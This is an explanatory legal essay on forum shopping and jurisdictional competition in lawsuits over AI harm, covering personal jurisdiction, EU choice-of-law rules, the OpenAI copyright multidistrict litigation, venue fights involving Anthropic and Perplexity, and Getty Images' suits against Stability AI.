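# Forum shopping and jurisdictional competition in lawsuits over harm from AI systems

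## How a court comes to hear a case, and why the choice matters

Forum shopping means choosing a court, from those that could hear a case, because it is likely to give a better result. The forum is the court, or the state or country where it sits. In jurisdictional competition, states or courts shape their law or procedure to attract companies or disputes. Critics often call this a race to the bottom, which pushes legal protection below what each state would choose alone. These ideas matter for harm from AI systems because a small number of companies, many of them in California, build chatbots and image generators that people use almost everywhere. Someone harmed by one of these systems may be able to sue in several places, and the company will often try to move the case to another.

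"Forum shopping" is usually a term of reproach. Juenger, in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International*, conceded that his topic "has a bad name" among judges, counsel and academics, who apply the term to litigants they think are exploiting the rules unfairly. Critics call the practice unfair because two people with the same injury can get different results, and wasteful because jurors may have to decide a dispute in which their state has no stake. Defenders reply that the rules themselves allow a case to be brought in several courts, and that a lawyer who ignored the best of them would serve the client badly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine, Inc* (1984), a New York resident sued an Ohio publisher for libel in New Hampshire, where the publisher sold 10,000 to 15,000 magazines a month. She chose New Hampshire because its time limit for suing had not yet run out. Justice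 Rehnquist saw nothing unusual in this, writing that countless plaintiffs look for a forum with favourable rules or sympathetic local people.

### One injury, five questions

Suppose a woman in Lisbon pays monthly for a chatbot. She asks it whether she can take two medicines together, it says yes, and she spends a month in hospital with liver damage. The developer is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. It has no office in Portugal, but it advertises there and takes payment in euros.

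Before a judge considers whether the developer was careless, the claimant needs to consider five other questions: whether the court has power over the developer, whether it is the right court within its own legal system, whether it will keep the case, whose law it will apply, and whether courts abroad will enforce its judgment. Good lawyers think about all five before they file, because a claimant who succeeds on the first four but cannot enforce the judgment may recover nothing and still have legal bills to pay.

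### Power over the developer

The constitutional guarantee of due process limits an American court's power over a particular defendant, which is called personal jurisdiction. General jurisdiction covers any claim, including one about events abroad, but a company faces it only where it is "essentially at home", normally the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. The woman in Lisbon can therefore sue the developer in Delaware or California, even if she has never been to either. Specific jurisdiction is available in more states, but it covers only claims that "arise out of or relate to" business the company deliberately did in the state.

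Two product liability cases show how much those words allow. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court of California* (2017), 678 people had sued in California, claiming that the blood thinner Plavix had damaged their health. Only 86 of them lived there; the other 592 came from 33 other states. The company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California between 2006 and 2012, and California's highest court applied a sliding scale under which the more business a company does in a state, the looser the link a claim needs to that state. The justices rejected this by eight votes to one. The nonresidents had not bought or taken Plavix in California or been harmed there, and having the same complaint as Californians did not link their claims to the state.

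The plaintiffs could still sue together in New York or Delaware, the company's home states. They could also sue in smaller groups where they lived, as the 92 Texans and 71 Ohioans among them probably could. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the result was hard on people whose claims are worth little alone. She also warned that it would make a nationwide mass action in state court impossible against defendants with different home states. That could matter a good deal for AI products, because one company often builds an application on a model that another company trained.

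Four years later, Ford tried to narrow the test further in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case about two crashes. Markkaya Gullett died in Montana after a tyre tread separated on her Explorer, and Adam Bandemer suffered brain damage in Minnesota when the airbag in a Crown Victoria did not open. Ford had first sold the two cars in Washington and North Dakota, and later owners had brought them to the states where they crashed. Ford argued that a state had power only if the company's conduct there had caused the claim, so the test would be met only where the car was first sold, designed or manufactured.

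A court can hear claims that "arise out of or relate to" a company's business in the state. Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, read the "or" to mean that a claim can relate to that business without arising from it. Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states, through 36 dealerships in Montana and 84 in Minnesota, and that was enough to let residents injured in their home state sue there. She wrote that the Plavix plaintiffs had been forum shopping, because they sued in a state they thought friendly even though their cases had no tie to it.

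An American harmed in Montana by following the chatbot's advice would rely on the Ford decision, and the argument looks good but not certain to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court expressly left internet transactions aside. It did not decide whether a hypothetical retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them through a website could be sued in every state where a decoy does harm. A developer with thousands of paying subscribers in Montana seems much closer to Ford than to the carver, but it may have no dealership, employee or server in the state, and Justice Kagan relied heavily on Ford's visible local business.

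*Forum Fights and Fundamental Rights* argues that American judges balance state interests against the defendant's rights and overlook the plaintiff's own right to choose a forum. *Realism, Formalism, and Personal Jurisdiction* proposes giving more weight to the plaintiff's connection to the forum state. That change would help people who sue where they live but do little for those who sue elsewhere in search of a better court.

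Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), or Brussels I bis, a claimant can ordinarily sue a company in the EU country where it is domiciled. In a tort case (a civil claim for a wrong that does not depend on a contract), she may instead sue where the harmful event occurred. According to *Jurisdiction in Tort Claims for Non-Physical Harm Under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice has read that phrase to cover both the place of the causing event and the place of the damage, but not a place where the victim only feels financial loss that follows from earlier damage elsewhere. Harm from a chatbot's bad investment advice is harder to locate than a physical injury such as liver damage.

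Those options apply to defendants from inside the EU. For defendants from outside it, such as the San Francisco developer, each country mostly applies its own national rules, with an exception for consumers. A consumer can sue over a contract in her home court, wherever the other party is domiciled, as long as that party directs its business to her country. The developer's terms of service may well contain a forum selection clause, a contract term naming the court in which the parties must bring disputes. EU law does not let a clause agreed before the dispute take away the consumer's right to sue at home. The woman in Lisbon could therefore ignore a clause that named California, at least for a claim under her contract. The developer's lawyers would certainly contest whether her bodily injury claim is a contract claim.

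In Canada, judges applying the common law (law that judges develop case by case) look for a "real and substantial connection" between the dispute and the province. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012) arose from two holidays in Cuba. Morgan Van Breda suffered catastrophic injuries on a beach and Claude Charron died while scuba diving, and a Cayman Islands company managed both hotels. Justice LeBel listed four facts that presumptively allow a province's courts to hear a tort case:

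- the defendant lives in the province;
- the defendant carries on business there;
- the defendant committed the tort there;
- someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2012 decision in Van Breda, a court has jurisdiction if one listed factor connects the case to the province, unless the defendant shows that the factor points to only a weak link. In Van Breda's case, the factor was a contract made in Ontario. The claimant's own residence and her continued suffering at home are not on the list. Carrying on business in the province is, but it requires some actual presence, such as an office or regular visits. Advertising there, or having a website that people there can open, is not enough. Justice LeBel left open whether online trade might count. The United States Supreme Court also set that question aside in 2021, and many chatbot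 cases are likely to depend on it.

### The right court, and whether it keeps the case

Even when a court system has power over the developer, venue rules determine which court within that system is the proper one. The question is more complicated in the United States, which has federal courts alongside those of each state. A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court (removal), and the federal judge can send it back (remand). Federal judges can also transfer a case to a more convenient district. When many similar cases are pending in federal courts, a panel of judges can assign them to one judge for the stages before trial, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation (MDL).

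These rules can move a case through several courts. In July 1976 a small plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers, all of them Scottish. A California court appointed Gaynell Reyno, the legal secretary of the lawyer who brought the case, to represent the passengers' estates. She had not known any of the dead. She sued the American makers of the plane and its propellers in a California state court, and admitted that she sued in the United States because its law was more favourable. Scotland did not recognise strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay without proof of fault. The manufacturers removed the case to federal court, won a transfer to Pennsylvania, and persuaded the judge to dismiss it so that the families could sue in Scotland. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981).

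The ground for dismissal was forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court with jurisdiction decline a case because another country's court is clearly more suitable. The defendant must request the dismissal and justify it. The Supreme Court of Canada requires the other court to be clearly more appropriate, so a judge who finds the two courts comparable should keep the case. American judges also ordinarily respect a plaintiff's choice of court, but *Piper* allows them to give it less weight when the plaintiff is foreign. Less generous law abroad usually doesn't prevent dismissal, unless the remedy there is so poor that it amounts to none. The woman from Lisbon would thus have a weaker claim to keep her case in a California court than a Californian with the same injury. The developer could agree to accept the jurisdiction of the Portuguese courts, as the manufacturers in *Piper* did with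 the Scottish courts, and ask the judge to dismiss her case.

### Whose law the court applies

A court uses its own choice-of-law rules to decide which law governs a case, and those rules may lead to the law of another state or country. A claimant can therefore get the forum they want without the law they want, or the reverse. The trial judge in *Piper* concluded that he would have to apply Pennsylvania law to the maker of the plane and Scottish law to the maker of the propellers, before the same jury. Even if Reyno had kept her American forum, she might not have had American law for her claim against the propeller maker. This is why, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed, plaintiffs will ordinarily pick the forum with the most advantageous choice-of-law rules.

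EU lawmakers have tried to stop plaintiffs from getting a different national law by choosing a different EU court. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, has the stated aim that every EU court outside Denmark should apply the same national law to the same dispute. For most torts, this is the law of the country where the damage occurs. For damage from a product, courts first look to the country where the victim habitually lives and apply its law if the maker marketed the product there. If it did not, they look to the country where the victim acquired the product, and then to the country where the damage occurred, again applying that country's law only if the maker marketed the product there.

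Both rules lead to Portuguese law for an illness in Lisbon. If the woman had taken the pills and fallen ill on a trip to Brazil, the general rule would point to Brazilian law and the product rule to Portuguese law, so whether a chatbot is a product could affect which country's law applies. Under either rule, a court could still apply another country's law if the case was "manifestly more closely connected" with that country, for example through a contract between the parties.

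Rome II does not cover evidence and procedure, so choosing to sue in Dublin rather than Lisbon still changes how a trial runs. It also excludes privacy and defamation, so if a chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal, different EU courts may apply different laws to the claim.

The United States has no such common rule, and its states also differ in their substantive law. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) noted that each state has its own tort law. They expected that states could differ on whether a developer is liable when a third party misuses its model, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings. If so, a claim over the same model failure could be worth a large sum under one state's law and nothing under another's.

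### Whether anyone abroad will enforce the judgment

A company's money in California is easier to reach with a California judgment than with a Lisbon one. Judgments circulate within the EU on the principle of mutual recognition, according to the European Parliament's *Jurisdiction, recognition and enforcement of judgments in civil and commercial matters* (2012), so a Lisbon judgment against a Dublin subsidiary would generally be recognised in Dublin. That system does not bind American judges, so the woman would have to ask a California court to recognise her judgment under California's rules, and the developer could raise its objections to the Portuguese court again.

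The need for foreign enforcement is thus a check on courts that claim too much power. Justice LeBel reasoned in *Van Breda* that judges who take a case because of a solid link to their territory can expect foreign judges to enforce the result, and should be ready to enforce foreign judgments that rest on similar links. If a court stretches its power to help a local claimant, she may be unable to collect on the judgment unless the company has local assets or badly wants to keep doing business there.

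### What litigants look for

*Reviewing US Domestic and Global Choice of Forum Doctrine* (2006) describes where a case proceeds as a matter of "surpassing importance", on which litigants will spend great resources. The obvious reason is money, since American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, while in Scotland the Scottish relatives in *Piper* could have sued only for "loss of support and society". Having a jury also matters in itself, because most other countries leave civil cases to judges, and companies tend to think jurors are less predictable.

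In AI cases, the disclosure of documents may matter as much as damages. The developer holds the safety tests, internal warnings and records of conversations, and claimants who cannot obtain them may be unable to prove their case. American courts order unusually broad disclosure before trial. They also allow class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of thousands with the same complaint. This is often the only practical way to pursue claims when each person has lost only twenty dollars.

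Legal costs also draw claimants to American courts. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose, and many claimants' lawyers work for a share of the winnings. In England and much of Canada the loser generally pays much of the winner's bill, a serious financial risk for an individual suing one of the world's richest companies. These differences help explain why the U.S. Supreme Court described American courts in 1981 as "extremely attractive to foreign plaintiffs", although scholars have since argued that those courts have become much less welcoming.

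Both sides also consider how quickly a court is likely to rule. A claimant with medical bills wants speed, while a company may prefer delay. But a company with a new product sometimes wants a quick ruling that the product is lawful. Lawyers on both sides also look at precedent, the earlier decisions that bind a judge. A company facing hundreds of similar suits may care less about the sum at stake in one of them than about which appeal court will rule first.

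### Who can move the connecting factor

Each of the rules above makes where a case is heard, or which law governs it, depend on a particular fact, called a connecting factor. Examples are the defendant's home, the place of injury, the place where someone copied a book, and the contract the user accepted. Much of the litigation over forums is about which fact counts, and it helps to ask who can change each one.

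Companies control many of the facts that determine which courts can hear a case against them. They decide where to incorporate and where to put the head office, and they can change both, though reincorporating costs far less than moving several thousand engineers. They choose the country in which to train a model. They write the terms of service, which users accept with a click, and only a legislature or a court can stop them from naming a distant forum. They also choose their markets. Justice Kagan wrote that because the rule in *Ford* is predictable, a company can arrange its conduct to reduce or avoid exposure to a state's courts. As a last resort, a company can leave the state, but few developers would do so to escape a lawsuit.

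Claimants have less room to choose a court. They almost never move home in order to sue, and they don't choose where they are injured, but they can choose whom to sue and who brings the claim. Under Brussels I bis, a claimant may sue several defendants in the home court of any one of them if the claims are closely connected, so adding a local distributor to the case can make a local court available. Reyno's appointment in California was a similar attempt to secure a court through the choice of who sued, and it failed.

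Which law governs liability also affects what states can gain by competing. If liability followed the place of incorporation, a developer could benefit from a state's lenient law by filing some paperwork to incorporate there, without losing any customers. Where liability follows the victim's home, lenient law helps much less, because the developer would still face Portuguese law over an injury in Lisbon wherever it had incorporated.

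## Authors and newspapers against OpenAI: San Francisco or New York

American copyright law is federal, so a novelist who sues an AI developer relies on the same statute in San Francisco as in New York. Choice of law therefore hardly matters in these cases, although it matters a good deal to the Canadian news publishers who sued OpenAI in Ontario. Writers, newspapers and OpenAI still argued from the autumn of 2023 to the spring of 2025 over which city's federal court should hear the cases. They cared about the timetable, which lawyers would be in charge, and which appeals court's earlier decisions the judge would have to follow.

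### The authors' suits and the timetable

On 28 June 2023 the novelist Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California, which sits in San Francisco. He alleged that the company had copied authors' books without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other writers sued there on 7 July, and a group that included the novelist Michael Chabon followed on 8 September. All three suits were proposed class actions on behalf of everyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a work that OpenAI had used for training.

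The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, filed a similar class action on 19 September in the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan. Non-fiction authors sued there in November, The New York Times sued on its own behalf on 27 December, and two more writers followed in January 2024. OpenAI first told the New York court that it would ask for a dismissal, a pause or a transfer to California because the California cases had come first, but it later dropped that plan.

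The timetable is the likely reason. On 6 October 2023 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, in San Francisco, had adopted the schedule that the authors there wanted. She would first decide whether to certify a class, meaning whether the named authors could represent all the others, and then consider summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. OpenAI had asked for the reverse order. The New York authors agreed to that order, and in return OpenAI agreed not to seek a transfer or a dismissal.

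The order of summary judgment and class certification matters because, under American law, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for it without proving any loss. For a class with half a million books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion, and few companies would want to risk a jury trial over that much money. A company that wins summary judgment before certification has beaten only the named authors, but it has done so without running that risk, and other authors may decide not to sue.

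On 8 February 2024, the California authors' lawyers asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to bar OpenAI from proceeding with the New York cases, accusing it of "forum shopping for the most favorable schedule" (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, *Notice of Motion and Motion to Enjoin Defendants and Their Counsel*, 2024). The term is odd for a defendant, but the charge has some merit, because OpenAI chose to stay in New York, where the Authors Guild had sued, once it had a better schedule there. The lawyers had their own motive, since the court that went ahead would probably decide who led the class and earned the largest fees.

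The California authors relied on the first-to-file rule, which judges developed to avoid duplicate work and conflicting rulings. When two federal courts have substantially similar cases, the later case normally gives way. Judges consider which suit came first and how similar the parties and issues are. The rule is discretionary, and judges make exceptions for bad faith, forum shopping, and anticipatory suits, in which someone who expects to be sued rushes to file first in a friendlier court. The California authors had a decent case on paper, because they had sued almost three months before anyone in New York and their proposed class covered the New York authors too.

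On 1 March 2024, Judge Martínez-Olguín denied the authors' motion to enjoin OpenAI. She found no precedent for barring a defendant from defending itself in a later suit, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín rejects Plaintiffs' motion in California case to enjoin OpenAI* (2024). She wrote that the forum-shopping argument "holds no sway", according to Eslinger's *OpenAI Judge Denies Writers' Calif. IP Case 'First-To-File' Bid* (2024). She had already dismissed most of the authors' claims in February.

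The California authors also asked to join the New York cases so that they could seek to have them dismissed, paused or moved. Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2024) denied the request on 1 April. He reasoned that the authors represent only themselves until a judge certifies a class, so his decisions in New York could not bind them. He also found that moving the cases would disrupt a timetable the parties had agreed to and started to follow. Neither judge gave the earlier filing any practical weight. Plaintiffs control when they sue, but OpenAI, the one party to both sets of cases with a clear right to object to defending itself twice, had traded away that objection.

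### Twelve cases, one judge

In December 2024 OpenAI changed course again and asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of seven federal judges, to gather twelve suits before one judge in San Francisco. Eight of the suits were in New York and four in California.

The panel may do this when cases in different districts share questions of fact and gathering them would be convenient for the parties and witnesses and make the litigation fairer and more efficient. It can pick any district. Any case still unresolved when the pre-trial stages end goes back to the court where it started.

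Most of the plaintiffs opposed the request, and their fallback was generally the court where they had already sued. Microsoft, a defendant in several New York cases, was content with either city. The New York authors also argued that their January 2024 agreement barred OpenAI from making the request.

The panel centralised the cases on 3 April 2025, but in New York. According to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025), every case would need the same evidence about how OpenAI trained its models, and the defendants had already handed over petabytes of data. Lawyers had questioned only four witnesses under oath, with at least forty more to come in the class actions alone, and the two sides could not agree on how to avoid questioning the same people twice. The panel answered the objection that novels, news articles and YouTube transcripts raise different claims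 by saying that one judge could run separate tracks. It did not decide what the January agreement meant, because it can centralise cases on its own initiative. It described this power, quoting an appeals court, as "unfettered by private agreements".

The panel chose New York because most of the cases were already there, and because Judge Stein, who had six of them, had put a lot of time into them. OpenAI had argued that it designed and trained its models in Northern California and kept the "overwhelming majority of relevant documents" there. The panel did not mention that argument when it explained its choice. The New York plaintiffs therefore kept the court they had chosen, although they had opposed centralisation.

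The California authors sued first and tried to stop the New York cases, but their own cases ended up in the New York court. The law professor Tyler Ochoa said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) that if anybody lost, it was the California authors' lawyers. The panel's order also limits what later plaintiffs can gain from their choice of court. The magazine publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in Delaware, and a group of academic and other non-book writers sued in San Francisco. Both cases are now before Judge Stein.

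### Where copyright owners sue, and why

The Northern District of California has received the most AI copyright suits. On 5 December 2025, the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 65 in the United States, including 31 in Northern California and 21 in the Southern District of New York. By April 2026 the two courts had 47 and 31, according to the site's *The Northern District of California is the epicenter of AI copyright lawsuits*, which noted that the OpenAI litigation inflates New York's number. The national total reached 138 on 29 August, according to the site's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). Copyright owners filed eight more in November, as Harfield (2026) reported in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

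These counts are a rough guide to where plaintiffs prefer to sue. The website counts each filing separately, even when judges later combine several into one case. Some plaintiffs also switch courts, as Getty Images did when it dropped its Delaware case against Stability AI and refiled in San Francisco.

Northern California is the simplest place to sue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Apple and Nvidia all have their headquarters there, so they cannot dispute the court's jurisdiction over them, and their engineers and documents are nearby. The drawback for plaintiffs, according to the litigator Avery Williams, is that lawyers see it as "a biz-friendly venue for technology disputes".

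New York is home to the Times, the Authors Guild and the largest American book publishers. Its appeal also depends on fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the work, with more protection for fiction than for factual writing;
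- how much of the work the defendant copied;
- the effect on the market for the original.

Federal trial judges must follow their regional appeals court on how to apply these factors. In New York that is the Second Circuit, and its decisions help both sides. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), it allowed Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because a working system for licensing such copies existed. Newspapers that sell licences to AI companies strongly favour the *Texaco* decision. Ochoa thought the Google decision was much closer to the OpenAI suits than the Second Circuit's later ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which favoured copyright owners. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Warhol ruling in 2023, so judges in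 San Francisco must follow it too.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has its own cases from the 1990s and 2000 in which companies copied software to learn how it worked and won on fair use. AI developers compare that copying to training. Neither city's precedent strongly favors one side, so precedent alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted San Francisco.

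Plaintiffs can choose to sue in Manhattan but generally cannot choose the judge, who may matter more than the city. Judge Stein had already let the main copyright claims of several news organisations go ahead, and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta, saw "significant risk" for OpenAI in the move to New York. Judges in the same courthouse also disagree. The news site Raw Story sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which in some circumstances forbids removing author names and copyright notices from works. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because she did not think American courts had traditionally recognised that kind of harm. Judge Stein, in the Times case, found that they had recognised something close enough. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes how Raw Story, after the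 panel sent its case to Judge Stein, asked him to reconsider her ruling in light of his own. He declined in June 2025, and Raw Story has taken the case to the Second Circuit.

### Why Anthropic left Nashville and Perplexity stayed in Manhattan

Some copyright owners sued outside the developer's home state, and two of those cases had different outcomes. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in Nashville, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced their song lyrics. Concord is based in Nashville, a centre of the music business. The publishers may also have chosen Nashville partly because the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee had rejected fair use in a well-known 1996 case about a copy shop that sold course packs to students.

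In June 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that his Tennessee court had no personal jurisdiction over Anthropic and transferred the case to Northern California rather than dismiss it. Anthropic ran its business from San Francisco. Tennesseans could use Claude, as could people in other states, but that did not tie the publishers' claims closely enough to Tennessee. Concord filed its second suit against Anthropic directly in California. Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft* reported that Sony Music and Warner Chappell also chose a California federal court.

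Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the owner of the New York Post sued Perplexity in Manhattan in October 2024. Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that retrieves web pages and writes a reply from them. The company, a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco, asked the court to dismiss the case or transfer it to California. Judge Katherine Polk Failla denied both requests in August 2025.

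Her reasons appear in Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc*. Perplexity rented an office in New York and employed staff there, including some of the engineers who maintained the website through which the alleged copying happened. It also had a web page inviting users to "Discover New York with Perplexity". New York's statute on jurisdiction covers claims that arise from business a company does in the state, and she found that the publishers' claims did. As a second ground, she held that the publishers had lost subscribers and licence fees in New York, and that Perplexity should have expected this.

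Venue followed almost automatically from personal jurisdiction, because a company can generally be sued for copyright infringement in any federal district that has personal jurisdiction over it. Perplexity asked for a transfer, and most of its engineers were in California, but the judge thought the publishers' choice of court outweighed that. Perplexity also relied on its user agreement, which named California courts. She rejected that argument because the publishers had opened the site only to investigate it and prepare their case, so they were not users in the ordinary sense.

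The plaintiffs who sued Perplexity in New York and Anthropic in Tennessee both chose a state where at least some of them had their main business, and both complained about a service that anyone in the state could open in a browser. The cases came out differently because Perplexity had an office and engineers in New York. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on similar visible local business in its decision about Ford's dealerships. Perplexity chose to have an office and staff in New York, and a developer that wants New York staff and customers probably has to accept New York lawsuits as well. Anthropic's success in Tennessee may be hard to repeat as developers open offices in more cities.

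A developer that cannot dispute a court's jurisdiction can still ask to move the case to a more convenient court. Elsevier and other publishers sued Meta in Manhattan, and by June 2026 Meta was trying to move the case to Northern California, where it already faced similar suits, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Proposed-Intervenor Dr. Kenneth Saladin loses bid to intervene in Elsevier v. Meta* (2026).

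### Whether the court has changed the result

Two rulings from June 2025 are the best evidence that the choice of court matters less than people assume. Both came from the Northern District of California, two days apart, in suits by authors whose books had been used to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held it to be fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but he thought that training on books without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The thirteen authors in his case had offered hardly any evidence of that effect. The law professor Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side.

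The two judges also differed over piracy, and that difference proved far more expensive. Both companies had downloaded books from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's collection of pirated books as a separate use from training and held that it was not fair. Judge Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were used for. The facts explain some of the difference, since Anthropic had kept the pirated copies as a permanent general library. But I doubt they explain all of it, and another judge could have treated either company's downloads the other way.

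Judge Alsup certified a class in July 2025, the first in an American AI copyright case. In August he refused to delay a December trial that could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Meta's victory applied only to the thirteen plaintiffs in that case, and other authors and publishers have since sued the company.

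In the Meta and Anthropic cases, the judges ruled on fair use before certifying any class, the sequence OpenAI had bargained for in New York. That sequence protected Meta, which won on the training claim, but did little for Anthropic, which won on training and lost on piracy. OpenAI also faces piracy claims. In October 2025, Judge Stein refused to strike the authors' allegations that OpenAI had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

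In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a different court reached the opposite result on quite different facts. Ross, a start-up, used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued in Delaware, where Ross was incorporated. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to decide fair use without a trial, but in February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, agreed on 29 September 2026 that the use was not fair.

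A California judge would probably have reached the same result, because Ross had copied from Westlaw to build a substitute for it. The Third Circuit distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, so Judge Stein could agree with the ruling and still find for OpenAI. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind judges in New York or California.

The main question in New York, whether the copying was fair use, is still open. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Stein to decide it without a trial, and on 6 November he approved 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers answer that the companies copied works without a licence in order to make products that compete with the originals.

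The facts before Judge Stein differ from those in California mainly because the New York plaintiffs complain about what ChatGPT writes as well as how OpenAI trained it. The authors in *Bartz* had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that Judge Stein let the New York authors' claims over outputs proceed in October 2025, relying on two ChatGPT responses about George R. R. Martin's novels. The newspapers allege that ChatGPT repeats or closely summarises their articles.

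OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about 1,200 per billion, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The rate is low, but it comes from OpenAI's witness, and the count leaves out the detailed summaries that the newspapers also complain about.

If the choice of New York changes the result, it will most likely be because of the Second Circuit's view of market harm. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects that court's decisions to guide Judge Stein, and points to a recent one that focuses on whether the new use substitutes for the original. The firm has represented Meta, so its reading is not neutral. But if Judge Stein adopts it, authors in New York could lose on the market-flooding theory that Judge Chhabria thought would usually win. In his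 *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) urges a similar result, arguing that individual copyrights are a poor fit for such a collective harm.

Either side could then appeal to the Second Circuit, while appeals in the California cases go to the Ninth Circuit. If the two courts disagreed, the U.S. Supreme Court would be more likely to step in, and Williams expects it to take up the question in any case. A single national rule on training would give copyright owners less reason to prefer one court over another. It would come too late to affect Anthropic's settlement, which won final approval in July 2026.

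## Getty Images against Stability AI: London, Delaware and San Francisco

Getty Images' choice of where to sue Stability AI mattered far more than it did for the writers suing OpenAI, who could rely on the same copyright statute in San Francisco and in New York. Getty had to choose between countries, and under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright law covers only acts done there. English copyright, for example, protects a photograph against copying in Manchester but not in Virginia.

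Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and other customers in more than 200 countries. Stability, an English start-up, launched Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written prompt into a picture, in August 2022. It admits that the training images included at least some from Getty's websites. The two companies have spent almost four years in court, much of it arguing over where the copying took place and which court should hear the case.

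### Two suits in three weeks

Getty issued its claim in the High Court in London on 16 January 2023 and sued in the federal court in Delaware on 3 February. London was the obvious place to begin, because Stability AI Limited is an English company and could not dispute the court's jurisdiction over it. English law also has no general fair use defence, only narrower exceptions, and the one for computer analysis of texts and images covers only non-commercial research. If Getty could show that the training took place in England, Stability would have few defences.

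Suing in Delaware protected Getty in case the training had taken place in the United States, and it offered American damages. English courts mainly compensate the owner for its loss, though they can award more for flagrant infringement, and they have no equivalent of the American minimum of $750 a work. Getty accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). If Getty had registered one per cent of them in time to qualify, that minimum would come to $90 million.

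English procedure also made a claim of this size awkward. Getty holds many of its pictures under exclusive licences from what it says are more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors, who each have a right to sue alongside it. It tried to have one photographer's company represent them all, but Stability successfully objected. In January 2025 the judge let Getty continue without them, but the court then had to examine a sample of 14 licence agreements at trial to decide whether Getty was entitled to sue.

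### Where the copying took place

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives an owner the exclusive right to copy a work "in the United Kingdom". English judges can sometimes apply foreign copyright law. In 2011, in a dispute over Star Wars stormtrooper helmets, the UK Supreme Court allowed a claim that a man living in England had infringed American copyright. Getty might therefore have asked the London judge to apply American law, including fair use, to training in the United States. Its claim relied on UK rights instead, so it had to prove that the copying took place in the UK.

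Training a model like Stable Diffusion involves several rounds of copying. The developers used parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links with captions compiled by a German non-profit. The list contains no pictures, so someone has to download each one. According to Stability's account in the High Court of England and Wales' *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Stability stored the downloaded pictures with Amazon's cloud service, fetched them during training, and made temporary copies in the processors' memory, all on a cluster outside the UK.

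The developers' location mattered less than that of the machines. Robin Rombach and a colleague, researchers at a university in Munich, used the cluster remotely to train the first version. A programmer in London could probably have done the same without making a copy in England.

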